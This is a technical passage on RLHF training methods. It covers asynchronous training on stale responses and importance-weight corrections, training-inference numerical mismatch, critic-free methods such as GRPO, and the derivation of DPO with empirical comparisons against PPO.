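RLHF tries to improve the average score of responses that the current policy would write. Old responses contain too many of the kind that the older policy favoured. The textbook correction, importance weighting, multiplies each response's contribution by

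w(y) = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

If the old policy wrote a response 10% of the time and the new one would write it 20% of the time, each copy counts double. With enough samples, this weighting gives the right average however old the data is, provided the old policy could have written everything the new one might.

The trouble is that this weight is a product of ratios, one for each token. If every token has become just 1% more likely, a response of 1,000 tokens has a weight of

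1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000

If every token has become 1% less likely, the weight is about 1/23,000. In practice some tokens become more likely and others less, which cancels part of the effect, but the weights still spread out as responses get longer. A few responses can then dominate the update. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Eight responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one has a weight of 9 and the other seven each have a weight of 1, it falls to 256/88, or about 2.9. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicted noisier updates. They lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and subtract a baseline chosen to reduce the noise. Their training stayed stable on maths, reasoning and tool-use tasks with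 data up to 128 steps old.

Most systems avoid using the full product of the token ratios. PPO corrects each token separately, which keeps the weights close to 1 but doesn't account for the chance that the new policy might never have written the preceding text. Developers can also truncate the ratio, for example by counting any value above 2 as 2. This prevents extreme weights but gives too little weight to the tokens whose probability has risen most under the new policy.

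A stricter option is to mask tokens with extreme ratios, giving them no weight. PPO's clipping still gives weight to a good token that has become much less likely, or a bad one that has become much more likely. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) mask both kinds. For maths problems, they kept only tokens with a ratio between 0.7 and 6. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps in their asynchronous runs, while GRPO with masking trained stably and raised the score on a 2025 maths competition from 84.2% to 93.5%. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion weights, used the full method.

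Stale data also exposes a problem with the centre of PPO's clipping range. The old policy in PPO has two jobs: it provides the probabilities for the correction, and it marks the point from which the new policy may not move too far. When the old policy is several versions behind, clipping holds the new one close to a worse model. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, separate the jobs with an objective that earlier researchers had developed for games:

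(π_prox / π_behav) · min(u · A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), where u = π_new / π_prox

Here π_behav is the policy that wrote the token, π_prox is the policy just before the current training step, and A is the advantage. Suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.20 when the response was written, 0.30 at the start of the training step and 0.33 now. In standard PPO the ratio is 0.33/0.20 = 1.65, which is above the limit of 1.2, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. In the separated version the ratio is 0.33/0.30 = 1.1, which is within the limits, so the token still contributes, with an extra weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 to correct for the older policy that wrote it.

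### How much staleness training tolerates

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments closest to learning from human preferences. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model with 6.7 billion weights in place of human judges. To control staleness, they generated N small batches at once and then made one update on each, so the last update used data that was N − 1 updates old.

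PPO did about equally well with N at 1 and 2, then got steadily worse as N rose towards 64. The stale runs reached the same win rate for a given KL divergence as the fresh ones, but they progressed more slowly. Online DPO, which generates two responses and trains the policy to prefer the one with the higher reward, was much less affected by stale data and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at N = 64. Generating two responses does not fully explain this, because fine-tuning on the better of two responses did not work well with stale data. Larger policies were also less affected by stale data, whereas larger reward models made no difference.

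The researchers then ran online DPO with the model training on responses it had written one step earlier. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a chatbot on eight GPUs. GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to human-written ones in 57.2% of comparisons for both the synchronous and asynchronous versions, but the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On school maths problems, asynchronous training took 129 minutes and reached 52.6% accuracy, compared with 218 minutes and 52.2% for synchronous training.

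In the chatbot test, one GPU only generated responses and the other seven only trained, so in the synchronous version either the one or the seven were always idle. A synchronous system that used the same GPUs for both tasks would have been a stronger baseline. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous software would probably outperform their setup.

When training was the slower stage, they also used the idle generation time to produce four responses per prompt instead of two, and trained on the best and worst. This let them halve the number of training steps, and the largest summarisation model reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as in the synchronous run. However, the policy moved further from its starting point, which increases the risk of over-optimisation.

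AReaL allows much older data, and its tests use maths and programming problems with automatic checks. It limits staleness by holding back new prompts. If B is the batch size, i is the current version and N is the number of responses requested so far, a new request must satisfy

⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + η

where η is the highest staleness allowed. With batches of 100, η at 4 and the policy at version 10, the system can request up to 1,500 responses in total. Training has already used 1,000 of them. The last of the other 500 will be in the batch that trains version 14, so their staleness is at most 4.

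Fu and colleagues varied this limit for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The table shows its scores on a 2024 maths competition, where it scored 29.3 before training.

| Highest staleness, in training steps | Standard PPO | Separated objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

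The separated objective kept the drop in score to about one point up to a staleness of 8. With standard PPO, the score at a staleness of 4 was lower than before training and far lower than at 8 or 16. This uneven pattern suggests that individual runs vary a lot, so small differences in the table mean little.

Most of the speedup came from allowing the first few steps of staleness. Training processed about 129,000 tokens per second with no staleness allowed and 269,000 with a limit of one step. At higher limits, throughput levelled off between roughly 357,000 and 397,000, so there is little reason to accept very old data.

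In full training runs, which allowed responses up to 8 versions old for maths and 4 for programming, AReaL scored within 1.5 points of its own synchronous version. Its best-known result, a 2.77-fold speedup, was also measured against that version. Verl was faster than the synchronous version, and AReaL's speedup over verl was between 1.5-fold and 2.3-fold, with the smallest gain on the largest model (32 billion weights).

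Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, take the opposite approach and accept data that is at most one version old. A limit this tight often leaves the training GPUs short of responses, so ReFlow fills up to half of each batch with responses it has already used. It gives these half the normal weight. In a batch that is half reused, they then account for a third of the update:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3

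The limits matter. When the researchers simply reused a fixed share of the previous step's responses, learning slowed and the final model was worse.

With an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, the training GPUs were idle 15.5% of the time under ReFlow, compared with 55.8% under verl's asynchronous version. Across maths, programming and tool-use tasks, ReFlow processed 1.07 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as three other systems. These throughput figures overstate ReFlow's advantage because they count a reused response each time the model trains on it. Plots of reward against elapsed time are better evidence, and they show ReFlow reaching similar rewards sooner. Tian and colleagues compared rewards during training, not scores on separate tests, so they could have missed a loss of performance on new problems.

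### Changing the weights in the middle of a response

When new weights arrive, AReaL interrupts the responses still in progress, discards their KV caches, reprocesses the text so far with the new weights and continues generating. Different parts of a response may therefore come from different versions of the policy. Fu and colleagues show that this is equivalent to sampling from a single policy that changes at certain points, so the correction still works if the system records each token's probability when it is generated. Interrupting responses increased generation speed by 12% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 17% for one with 7 billion.

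Reprocessing takes a lot of compute when responses are long. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Meituan that avoids it by running several versions of the policy at once. The version that starts a response also finishes it. New prompts go mostly to the latest version, and the system reassigns GPUs as older versions finish their responses. It can also move an unfinished response and its KV cache to other GPUs running the same version, where the cache is still valid because the weights are the same.

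DORA allows a fixed number of model versions at once, three in the tests, and must finish all responses from the oldest before adding another. Reassigning GPUs was essential. Without it, generation for a model with 560 billion weights took 2.3 times as long as in a synchronous system.

Training a 32-billion-weight model on maths problems with 128 GPUs was 2.12 times as fast as with the team's own synchronous system, but only 1.11 times as fast as with partial rollout, which pauses unfinished responses and resumes them with the new weights. In production, on 4,096 processors, generation was 3.6 times as fast for maths and tool use and up to 6.2 times as fast for agents.

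Over 100 training steps, DORA's reward stayed close to that of synchronous training, while partial rollout and a run trained on responses one step old both ended with lower rewards. Staleness alone can't explain this ranking, since the run with one-step-old responses used fresher data than DORA did. Variation between runs may be part of the reason.

Hu and colleagues also argue that stale responses are no worse than fresh ones. In their logs, 58.9% of fresh responses were correct, compared with 55.6% of those one version old. They attribute the gap to difficulty, because hard problems need longer answers, and the model is more likely to be updated before a long answer is finished. When they grouped prompts by difficulty, the gap almost vanished. Their explanation is plausible, but this test doesn't establish it, because they measured difficulty by the share of responses that were correct.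 That is the same quantity they were comparing, so the gap within each group was bound to be small.

Their mathematical guarantee is also weak for language models. Under it, the possible harm from old data grows no faster than the staleness limit, but the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². This factor is infinite when the discount factor γ is 1, the usual choice for these models.

### DeepSeek's production system

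By September 2026, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek was using asynchronous generation for nearly all reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a model with 552 billion weights in its main network. Generation and training take turns on the same GPUs, so engineers don't have to decide how many to give each. With asynchronous generation, training no longer waits for unfinished responses.

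DeepSeek tested three ways to keep the number of responses in progress constant. Adding a whole batch of prompts after each training step made the training metrics oscillate severely. Adding a prompt whenever all the responses to an earlier one had finished was smoother, but it stalled when one of those responses ran long. The final version counts individual responses. If each prompt needs eight, the system sends out a new prompt after any eight responses finish, even if they belong to different prompts.

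Once enough responses have finished, generation stops at the next token and training begins. The system saves the KV caches of the unfinished responses and reuses them with the new weights. This avoids the reprocessing that AReaL does, but the continuation is an approximation. The new weights use intermediate results that the old weights computed, so the probabilities match neither version exactly. Because generation can stop quickly, the training job can also give up its GPUs promptly when the cluster needs them for something else.

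Asynchronous runs also start with a bias towards short responses, which finish first. Suppose half of all responses take one minute, the other half take ten, and the system keeps 200 in progress. In the first minute, 100 short responses finish. Half of their replacements are short too, so another 50 finish in the second minute, then 25, and so on. Almost 200 short responses finish before the first long one. The mix evens out later, but the earliest batches contain only short responses.

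This could teach the model to favour short answers, and it delays some of the most useful examples. With GRPO, the model learns only from prompts whose responses earn different rewards. In DORA's logs, prompts with 8 to 11 correct responses out of 16 had four times the reward variance of those with 15 or 16 correct, and their responses were about 26% longer.

DeepSeek discards some of the short responses that come back early and limits how many responses from each dataset can be in progress. It controls staleness by capping the share of old data in training and masking tokens that are too old. The report is good evidence that asynchronous training can produce a strong model, but it gives no speedup and doesn't test these measures separately, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

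### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

Even a response written moments ago by the latest weights can be slightly off-policy, because of the mismatch between the inference engine and the training software. It arises because the result of computer arithmetic depends on the order of operations. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, the representable numbers just above 256 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 and rounding gives 256 again, so

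(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Differences in how the two programs split a model across GPUs can change this order. The number of responses in a batch can also change it, so one engine may give the same text different probabilities at different times. The gaps are tiny, but they can add up as staleness does. If they averaged 0.1% per token in the same direction, the weight of a 10,000-token response would be off by a factor of about 22,000.

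In 2025, researchers began to treat this mismatch as a cause of failed runs, as in the September paper *When Speed Kills Stability: Demystifying RL Collapse from the Training-Inference Mismatch*, cited by Tian and colleagues. Researchers working on numerical precision and nondeterminism that year pursued two remedies. Engineers can rewrite GPU routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which makes results repeatable but often slower. They can also switch to float16, another two-byte format, whose numbers are eight times more closely spaced but cover a much smaller range, so very large or very small values can be lost.

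Developers can also correct for the mismatch during training. The gap between the new policy's probabilities and those the engine recorded comes partly from staleness and partly from differences in arithmetic. Separating the two requires running the old weights through the training software, which is impractical when several versions of the model wrote one response. Hou and colleagues therefore compare the new policy with the engine's recorded probabilities and mask any token where the combined gap is too large.

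The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have router scores of 0.301 and 0.300 and only one of them can be chosen, a rounding error can change which one processes the token, so the model does a different calculation instead of a slightly inaccurate version of the same one.

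Routing replay prevents this by recording which experts the engine chose and using the same ones in training. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), cited in *EPIC* (2026), is an early paper on the problem. With 40 layers, eight experts chosen per layer and two bytes per choice, the records take up only 640 bytes per token, or about 10 megabytes for a 16,000-token response.

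Asynchronous training complicates routing replay because the router changes along with the rest of the weights. When several versions of the model have each written part of a response, DeepSeek joins the routing records from each part instead of recomputing the routing with the latest weights. Training then uses the same experts that generated the text, but it may update experts that the current router would no longer choose.

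### The case for staying synchronous

The strongest evidence against stale data comes from *RollVerify*, in which Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on maths problems with and without partial rollout. Partial rollout reduced the compute used from 98.1 GPU-days to 51.6, but the average score on four tests fell from 57.3 to 45.9. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights lost 9.4 points.

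Limiting staleness helped only a little. A smaller model scored 29.4 on a maths competition with synchronous training. With partial rollout, it scored 19.5 without a staleness limit and 21.2 when the researchers discarded anything more than one version old. They argue that age is a poor measure of the problem because what matters is how much the token probabilities have changed, which they measure as the average distance of the probability ratio from 1. For example, if three tokens have ratios of 1.02, 0.97 and 1.01, the average distance is 0.02.

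Discarding responses with an average above 0.005 restored the score to 29.9, but wasted so much text that training took 33.3 GPU-days, compared with 30.1 for the synchronous run. RollVerify therefore keeps an unfinished response up to the point where the probabilities have shifted too far, and has the new policy write the rest. With this method, the 8-billion-weight model scored 57.2 after 57.5 GPU-days of training.

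| Method | Tasks | Oldest data | Quality compared with synchronous training | Speedup over a synchronous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO (Noukhovitch and colleagues) | Chat, school maths | 1 update | About the same | 1.6–1.7 |
| AReaL | Maths, programming | 8 steps for maths, 4 for programming | Within 1.5 points | 1.5–2.3 |
| DORA | Maths | 3 versions | Similar training reward | 1.7–2.1 |
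| Partial rollout (Yao and colleagues) | Maths | Several versions | 9–11 points lower | 1.9–2.0 |
| RollVerify | Maths | Several versions, with shifted text removed | About the same | 1.7 |

The poor results for partial rollout are compatible with AReaL's good ones. AReaL also pauses and resumes responses, but it uses the separated objective, and without that objective its scores fell by as much as 19 points. AReaL also started with models that had already learned to reason at length, while Yao and colleagues started with pretrained models, whose probabilities may change faster in training. The safe staleness limit may therefore depend on the model.

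Synchronous training has no such limit to tune, and a failed run has fewer possible causes. It can also recover some of the idle time. The gradient for a batch is a sum over its responses, so a program that makes only one update per batch can process each response as it finishes and change the weights at the end. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that overlaps generation and training while remaining strictly on-policy. The system still has to wait for the longest response before updating the weights.

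Other researchers think it is better to use algorithms designed for old data than to adapt on-policy ones. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that one such method equalled or beat GRPO on competition maths and programming while needing fewer samples. Another paper, *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, also covers preference tuning and reports speedups of four times or more on models with up to 7 billion weights.

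For classic RLHF, the choice to train on older responses depends mainly on response length. Fu and colleagues found that AReaL's advantage can shrink with shorter texts, because the GPUs assigned to generation no longer keep up with training. GPUs also spend less time waiting when responses are only a few hundred tokens long, so there is less time to save. The chatbot experiment suggests that training on responses one step old is safe at that length, although its preference labels came from GPT-4o. Much older data has been tested mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. Those tests don't cover a risk that comes with a learned reward model. A policy trained on stale responses could drift into text that the reward model scores inaccurately before fresh samples show the drift.

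## Methods that remove the critic, the reward model or the sampling

Asynchronous training keeps every part of the RLHF loop but changes when each part runs. Several other methods remove the critic, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) also removes the reward model and the generation stage. Removing parts reduces the resources needed for training, but it can also reduce quality or move the work elsewhere.

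### Replacing the critic with a simple baseline

REINFORCE, a much older algorithm than PPO, can replace the critic with a simpler estimate of the expected reward. It treats the whole response as one action and changes the policy's weights in the direction

(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here R is the response's reward, including any KL penalty, and b is a baseline, such as the usual reward for that prompt. The difference R − b is the response's advantage. The last term is the direction that most increases the response's log-probability.

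Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise in the updates without changing their average, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between response A, with a reward of 11, and response B, with a reward of 10, and one weight sets the log-odds of A. With no baseline, sampling A changes that weight by 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and sampling B changes it by 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average is 0.25 in A's favour, but the individual updates are much larger and have opposite signs. With a baseline of 10.5, either sample changes the weight by 0.25.

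ReMax uses the score of a second response as its baseline. In that response, the policy always picks the most probable token. If it scores 0.4 and the sampled response scores 0.7, the sampled response gets an advantage of 0.3. ReMax has to generate and score the second response but doesn't train on it.

Leave-one-out methods sample several responses to each prompt and train on all of them. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1. For the first, the others average 1/3, so its advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For the second, the others average 2/3, so its advantage is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3.

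### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

For scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, and the policy trains on PPO's clipped objective. If only one of the four responses scored 1, its advantage would be 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect.

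Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in a learned reward model's scores. Scores of 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02 produce advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1, although differences that small may be mostly noise. A related method, REINFORCE++, avoids this by normalising with one running mean and variance for all prompts (*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, 2026). But a shared mean makes every response to an easy prompt look good.

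GRPO's treatment of length can also distort training. The loss given in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) divides each response's total by its number of tokens, so training discourages each token of a bad answer less when the answer is long. With an advantage of −1, each token carries a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer.

### What a group costs

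Removing the critic cuts the memory needed from 252 gigabytes for four models to 140 for the remaining three, by the earlier count for models with 7 billion weights each. Developers also no longer have to keep a critic accurate.

In exchange, they must generate several responses per prompt or cover fewer prompts. Hou and colleagues used batches of 128 responses. With GRPO, each batch held eight responses to each of 16 prompts, while their own method, which has a critic, used one response to each of 128 prompts.

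Groups also cause delays in asynchronous training, because none of a group's responses can be used until the last one finishes. Zhao and colleagues found that 2.18% of responses exceeded 16,000 tokens. At that rate, about 16% of groups of eight would contain at least one such response, assuming independent lengths. Some agents get only one attempt at a task, so there are no other responses to compare it with.

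Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model using automatic checks as rewards and found that bringing back the critic improved results. Both methods in the table mask tokens whose probabilities have changed too much.

| Test | GRPO | One response and a critic |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME (mathematics) | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT November 2025 (mathematics) | 84.0% | 88.3% |
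| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 27.0% | 29.8% |

The critic needed special care, so the researchers trained it in advance on a large dataset, updated it twice for every policy update and froze its attention layers. On the mathematics tests, a version of their method that kept only the masking beat GRPO by just 0.7 to 2.7 points. Replacing the critic with the average of each prompt's eight most recent rewards did much worse than the full method. A good critic can therefore be worth the memory it uses, but a carelessly trained one may improve little on a group average.

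### Keeping only the best response

Rejection sampling simplifies the update further, to supervised fine-tuning on the best of several responses. Meta used it for most versions of its Llama 2 chat model. The update resembles REINFORCE with a weight of 1 for the best response and 0 for the rest.

The method needs no critic, and developers can run generation, scoring and training as separate jobs. It also limits how far the policy moves in one round. Choosing the best of n responses produces a KL divergence of at most

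log n − (n − 1)/n

or about 1.8 for n = 16. But the policy has to write 16 responses for every one it trains on, and it learns nothing directly from the 15 that lost. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, still lists rejection sampling among the main alignment methods, alongside RLHF and DPO.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

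All these methods still sample responses and score them. DPO avoids both by using the exact solution to the RLHF objective:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π\* is the ideal policy, and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0. With β at 1, the ideal policy gives the better response a probability of 0.73, as in the earlier example. With β at 0.5, that probability is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88.

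RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the policy. DPO turns the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example with β at 1, the better response's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.38. The other response's probability falls to 0.27, which gives a logarithm of −0.62. Adding log Z, which is 0.62, to each logarithm recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

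Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses to a prompt have the same Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log(π\*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π\*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

Here y_w is the response that people chose and y_l is the one they rejected. DPO replaces the unknown ideal policy with the policy in training, π, and makes people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is

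loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

This is the reward model's loss from classic RLHF, with a ratio of probabilities in place of the score. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the quantity inside the sigmoid, called the margin, is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3, with β at 0.1, the margin becomes 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

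### What is left to run

DPO still requires an SFT model and a set of comparisons, but the training itself is one ordinary job on existing text. Because the model generates no responses during training, developers don't have to wait for the longest ones to finish, maintain a KV cache or move weights to an inference engine.

Only the policy and the frozen reference model remain. At 7 billion weights each, they need 126 gigabytes, half as much as PPO's four models. Because the responses never change, developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them and unload the model. Training then needs about as much memory for weights and optimizer data as SFT, although each example contains two responses.

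*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the time DPO saves. Training a 13-billion-weight model on about 61,000 comparisons took nine hours with DPO, possibly on only 128 of Google's TPU chips. PPO took three days on 256 chips, plus about ten hours to train the reward model. Generation took up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

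DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy if the Bradley-Terry model is right and the data are unlimited. But DPO trains an approximation to that policy, according to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026). With a finite dataset, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same number leaves DPO's loss unchanged. The table shows two policies for a prompt where people have compared only responses A and B.

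| Response | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 40% | 72% | 9% |
| B (rejected) | 40% | 8% | 1% |
| Everything else | 20% | 20% | 90% |

Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, so they have the same loss. But policy 2 mostly generates text that nobody has judged, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for policy 1. PPO would sample this unjudged text, score it and apply a larger KL penalty. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a similar counterexample with three responses.

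The problem also appears in practice. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked the probability of the chosen responses during training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. This probability fell in all their experiments, and fell most when the data were fixed. The policy could still satisfy the loss because the probability of the rejected responses fell even more. The policy still improved, but the result shows that the method does not simply teach it to write the chosen responses.

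### Changing the loss

Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO, some to reduce overfitting. If people always prefer A to B, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between them grows, so the loss doesn't stop the policy from moving further from the reference model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead minimises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) modifies DPO to account for how much better the chosen response is, which the ordinary loss ignores.

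| Variant | Change | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Squared error around a target margin | Limits how far each pair pushes the policy |
| KTO | Labels of good or bad for single responses | Needs no pairs |
| SimPO | Average log-probability per token replaces the ratio to the reference | Needs no reference model |
| ORPO | Adds a preference term to the SFT loss | Combines two stages and needs no reference model |
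| DPO with an offset | Larger required margin for stronger preferences | Uses graded comparisons |

The choice of loss may matter less than the number of variants suggests. Raheja and Pochhi write that SimPO outperforms DPO, but Ivison and colleagues note that comparisons up to mid-2024 had mostly found the variants similar. The *rlhf roundup 2024* in Interconnects, a newsletter on language-model training, reports that one open-source library already offered seven loss functions for DPO, and that switching algorithms usually made less difference than switching datasets.

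### PPO against DPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* compared PPO with DPO and an iterative version of DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. According to Ivison and colleagues' summary, DPO did poorly when the comparisons contained text unlike the base model's own output, while PPO and iterative DPO did better in that case and overall on safety and code. The programming runs used test cases for rewards, so they are weaker evidence about rewards learned from people.

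Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO under more controlled conditions. They started from the 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, an open model based on Llama 2, and used five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO trained directly on the comparisons, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same comparisons and generated responses to the same prompts. The table shows average scores over 11 tests, grouped into six equally weighted categories. The SFT model scored 56.8.

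| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (users' choices) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI judgements) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI judgements) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO overall in every comparison, by an average of 0.7 points. In coding, it scored higher with all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points. Its 2.3-point average advantage in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where the safety score fell from 91.8 before training to 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. On truthfulness, PPO scored 2.5 points lower on average.

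The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Models trained with DPO on each of 14 datasets had average scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from better comparison data than from switching to PPO.

In this experiment, PPO's lead over DPO also depended on generating responses in small, fresh batches. Raising the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 512 cut training time from 60 hours to 12, but PPO's average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, barely above the 61.0 that DPO scored on the same data.

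### Why training on new responses helps

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and their data. To isolate the effect of the data, Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss in both online and offline runs. In online runs, the current policy generated the responses, and a preference model trained on the original comparisons selected the preferred ones. Offline runs used those comparisons directly. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger "gold" model in place of human judges, theirs with 11 billion parameters.

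On all four datasets, the online policies reached a higher peak win rate than the offline ones and usually did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The researchers deliberately ignored how much compute each method used, so their results don't show which is better given the same amount of compute.

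They then tested several explanations. One was that online training sees a wider range of responses. To check this, they saved all the data from an online run and shuffled it for an offline one. Training on the same data in its original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. With the order shuffled, performance was hardly better than with the original comparisons, except on Chatbot Arena. Slight shuffling did no harm. The advantage of online training seems to come from training the policy on responses close to what it currently writes.

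To test whether the original responses were too poor, the researchers generated a new offline dataset with the best online policy, but the resulting model improved only slightly on its SFT starting point. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. Good examples are less useful for offline training if the policy would rarely write them.

The gap between online and offline methods may also arise because the separate preference models judge responses more accurately than offline policies do. The preference models classified 70–90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies, used as classifiers, peaked at about 70%. But the online policies wrote better responses than the offline ones despite scoring below 50% on the original comparisons, so improving a policy's ability to rank fixed pairs is unlikely to close the gap.

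Ivison and colleagues also found that a better reward model can improve the policy only slightly. They increased the reward model's size from 13 billion to 70 billion weights and kept the same training data. When each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the gain over the SFT model rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points. But the average score of the policy trained with PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly because it improved at school mathematics.

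Larger policies and a different loss didn't remove the gap between online and offline training either. The gap shrank only slowly as Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion weights. When they fine-tuned on the better of two responses, online training kept its advantage on most datasets, but with this loss shuffled online data worked about as well as fresh data. The importance of training order may therefore depend on the loss.

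Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare theoretically how much of the space of possible responses the data must cover for offline and online methods. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the result is that offline methods need data that cover whatever any policy might write, while online methods need only cover what the best policy would write. If the original data source wrote a certain kind of response 0.1% of the time and the trained policy writes it half the time, the policy relies 500 times as heavily on that part of the data. Online training can sample and score such responses.

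Other explanations concern what the models can represent. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, first posted in 2025, proves that RLHF, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent its target. It also constructs a case where the reward depends on only a few features, and a separate reward model can learn it from far fewer comparisons than DPO needs.

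These explanations are compatible. The shuffling experiment is the strongest evidence that training on the policy's own responses helps, because it changed only the order of the data. But it used small models and simulated preferences, so the size of the benefit for a large assistant is uncertain.

### Bringing generation back

The natural remedy is to repeat DPO on new data. In each round, the policy generates at least two responses to each prompt, people or a reward model choose between them, and DPO trains the policy on those preferences. Tang and colleagues note that an offline method with constantly refreshed data is effectively an online one. Repeating DPO this way requires the generation stage again, and also a reward model unless people judge every pair.

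The number of rounds determines how much of the engineering burden returns. Ivison and colleagues' PPO run used about 61,000 prompts in batches of 64, so it stopped to generate about 950 times. Three rounds of DPO with two responses to every prompt would require six times as many responses, but only three long generation jobs. An inference engine could keep its batches full for most of each job and would need new weights only a few times. Most of the scheduling problems return if every update requires a new batch of responses, as in the online DPO that Noukhovitch and colleagues tested.

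The table gives the memory for models with 7 billion weights each, if all of them are loaded at once.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | New responses per prompt | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward | Usually 1 | 252 GB |
| ReMax | Policy | Reference, reward | 2 | 140 GB |
| Leave-one-out, GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward | Several | 140 GB |
| Rejection sampling | Policy | Reward | Several | 126 GB |
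| DPO | Policy | Reference | None | 126 GB |
| Repeated or online DPO | Policy | Reference, reward | At least 2 | 140 GB |

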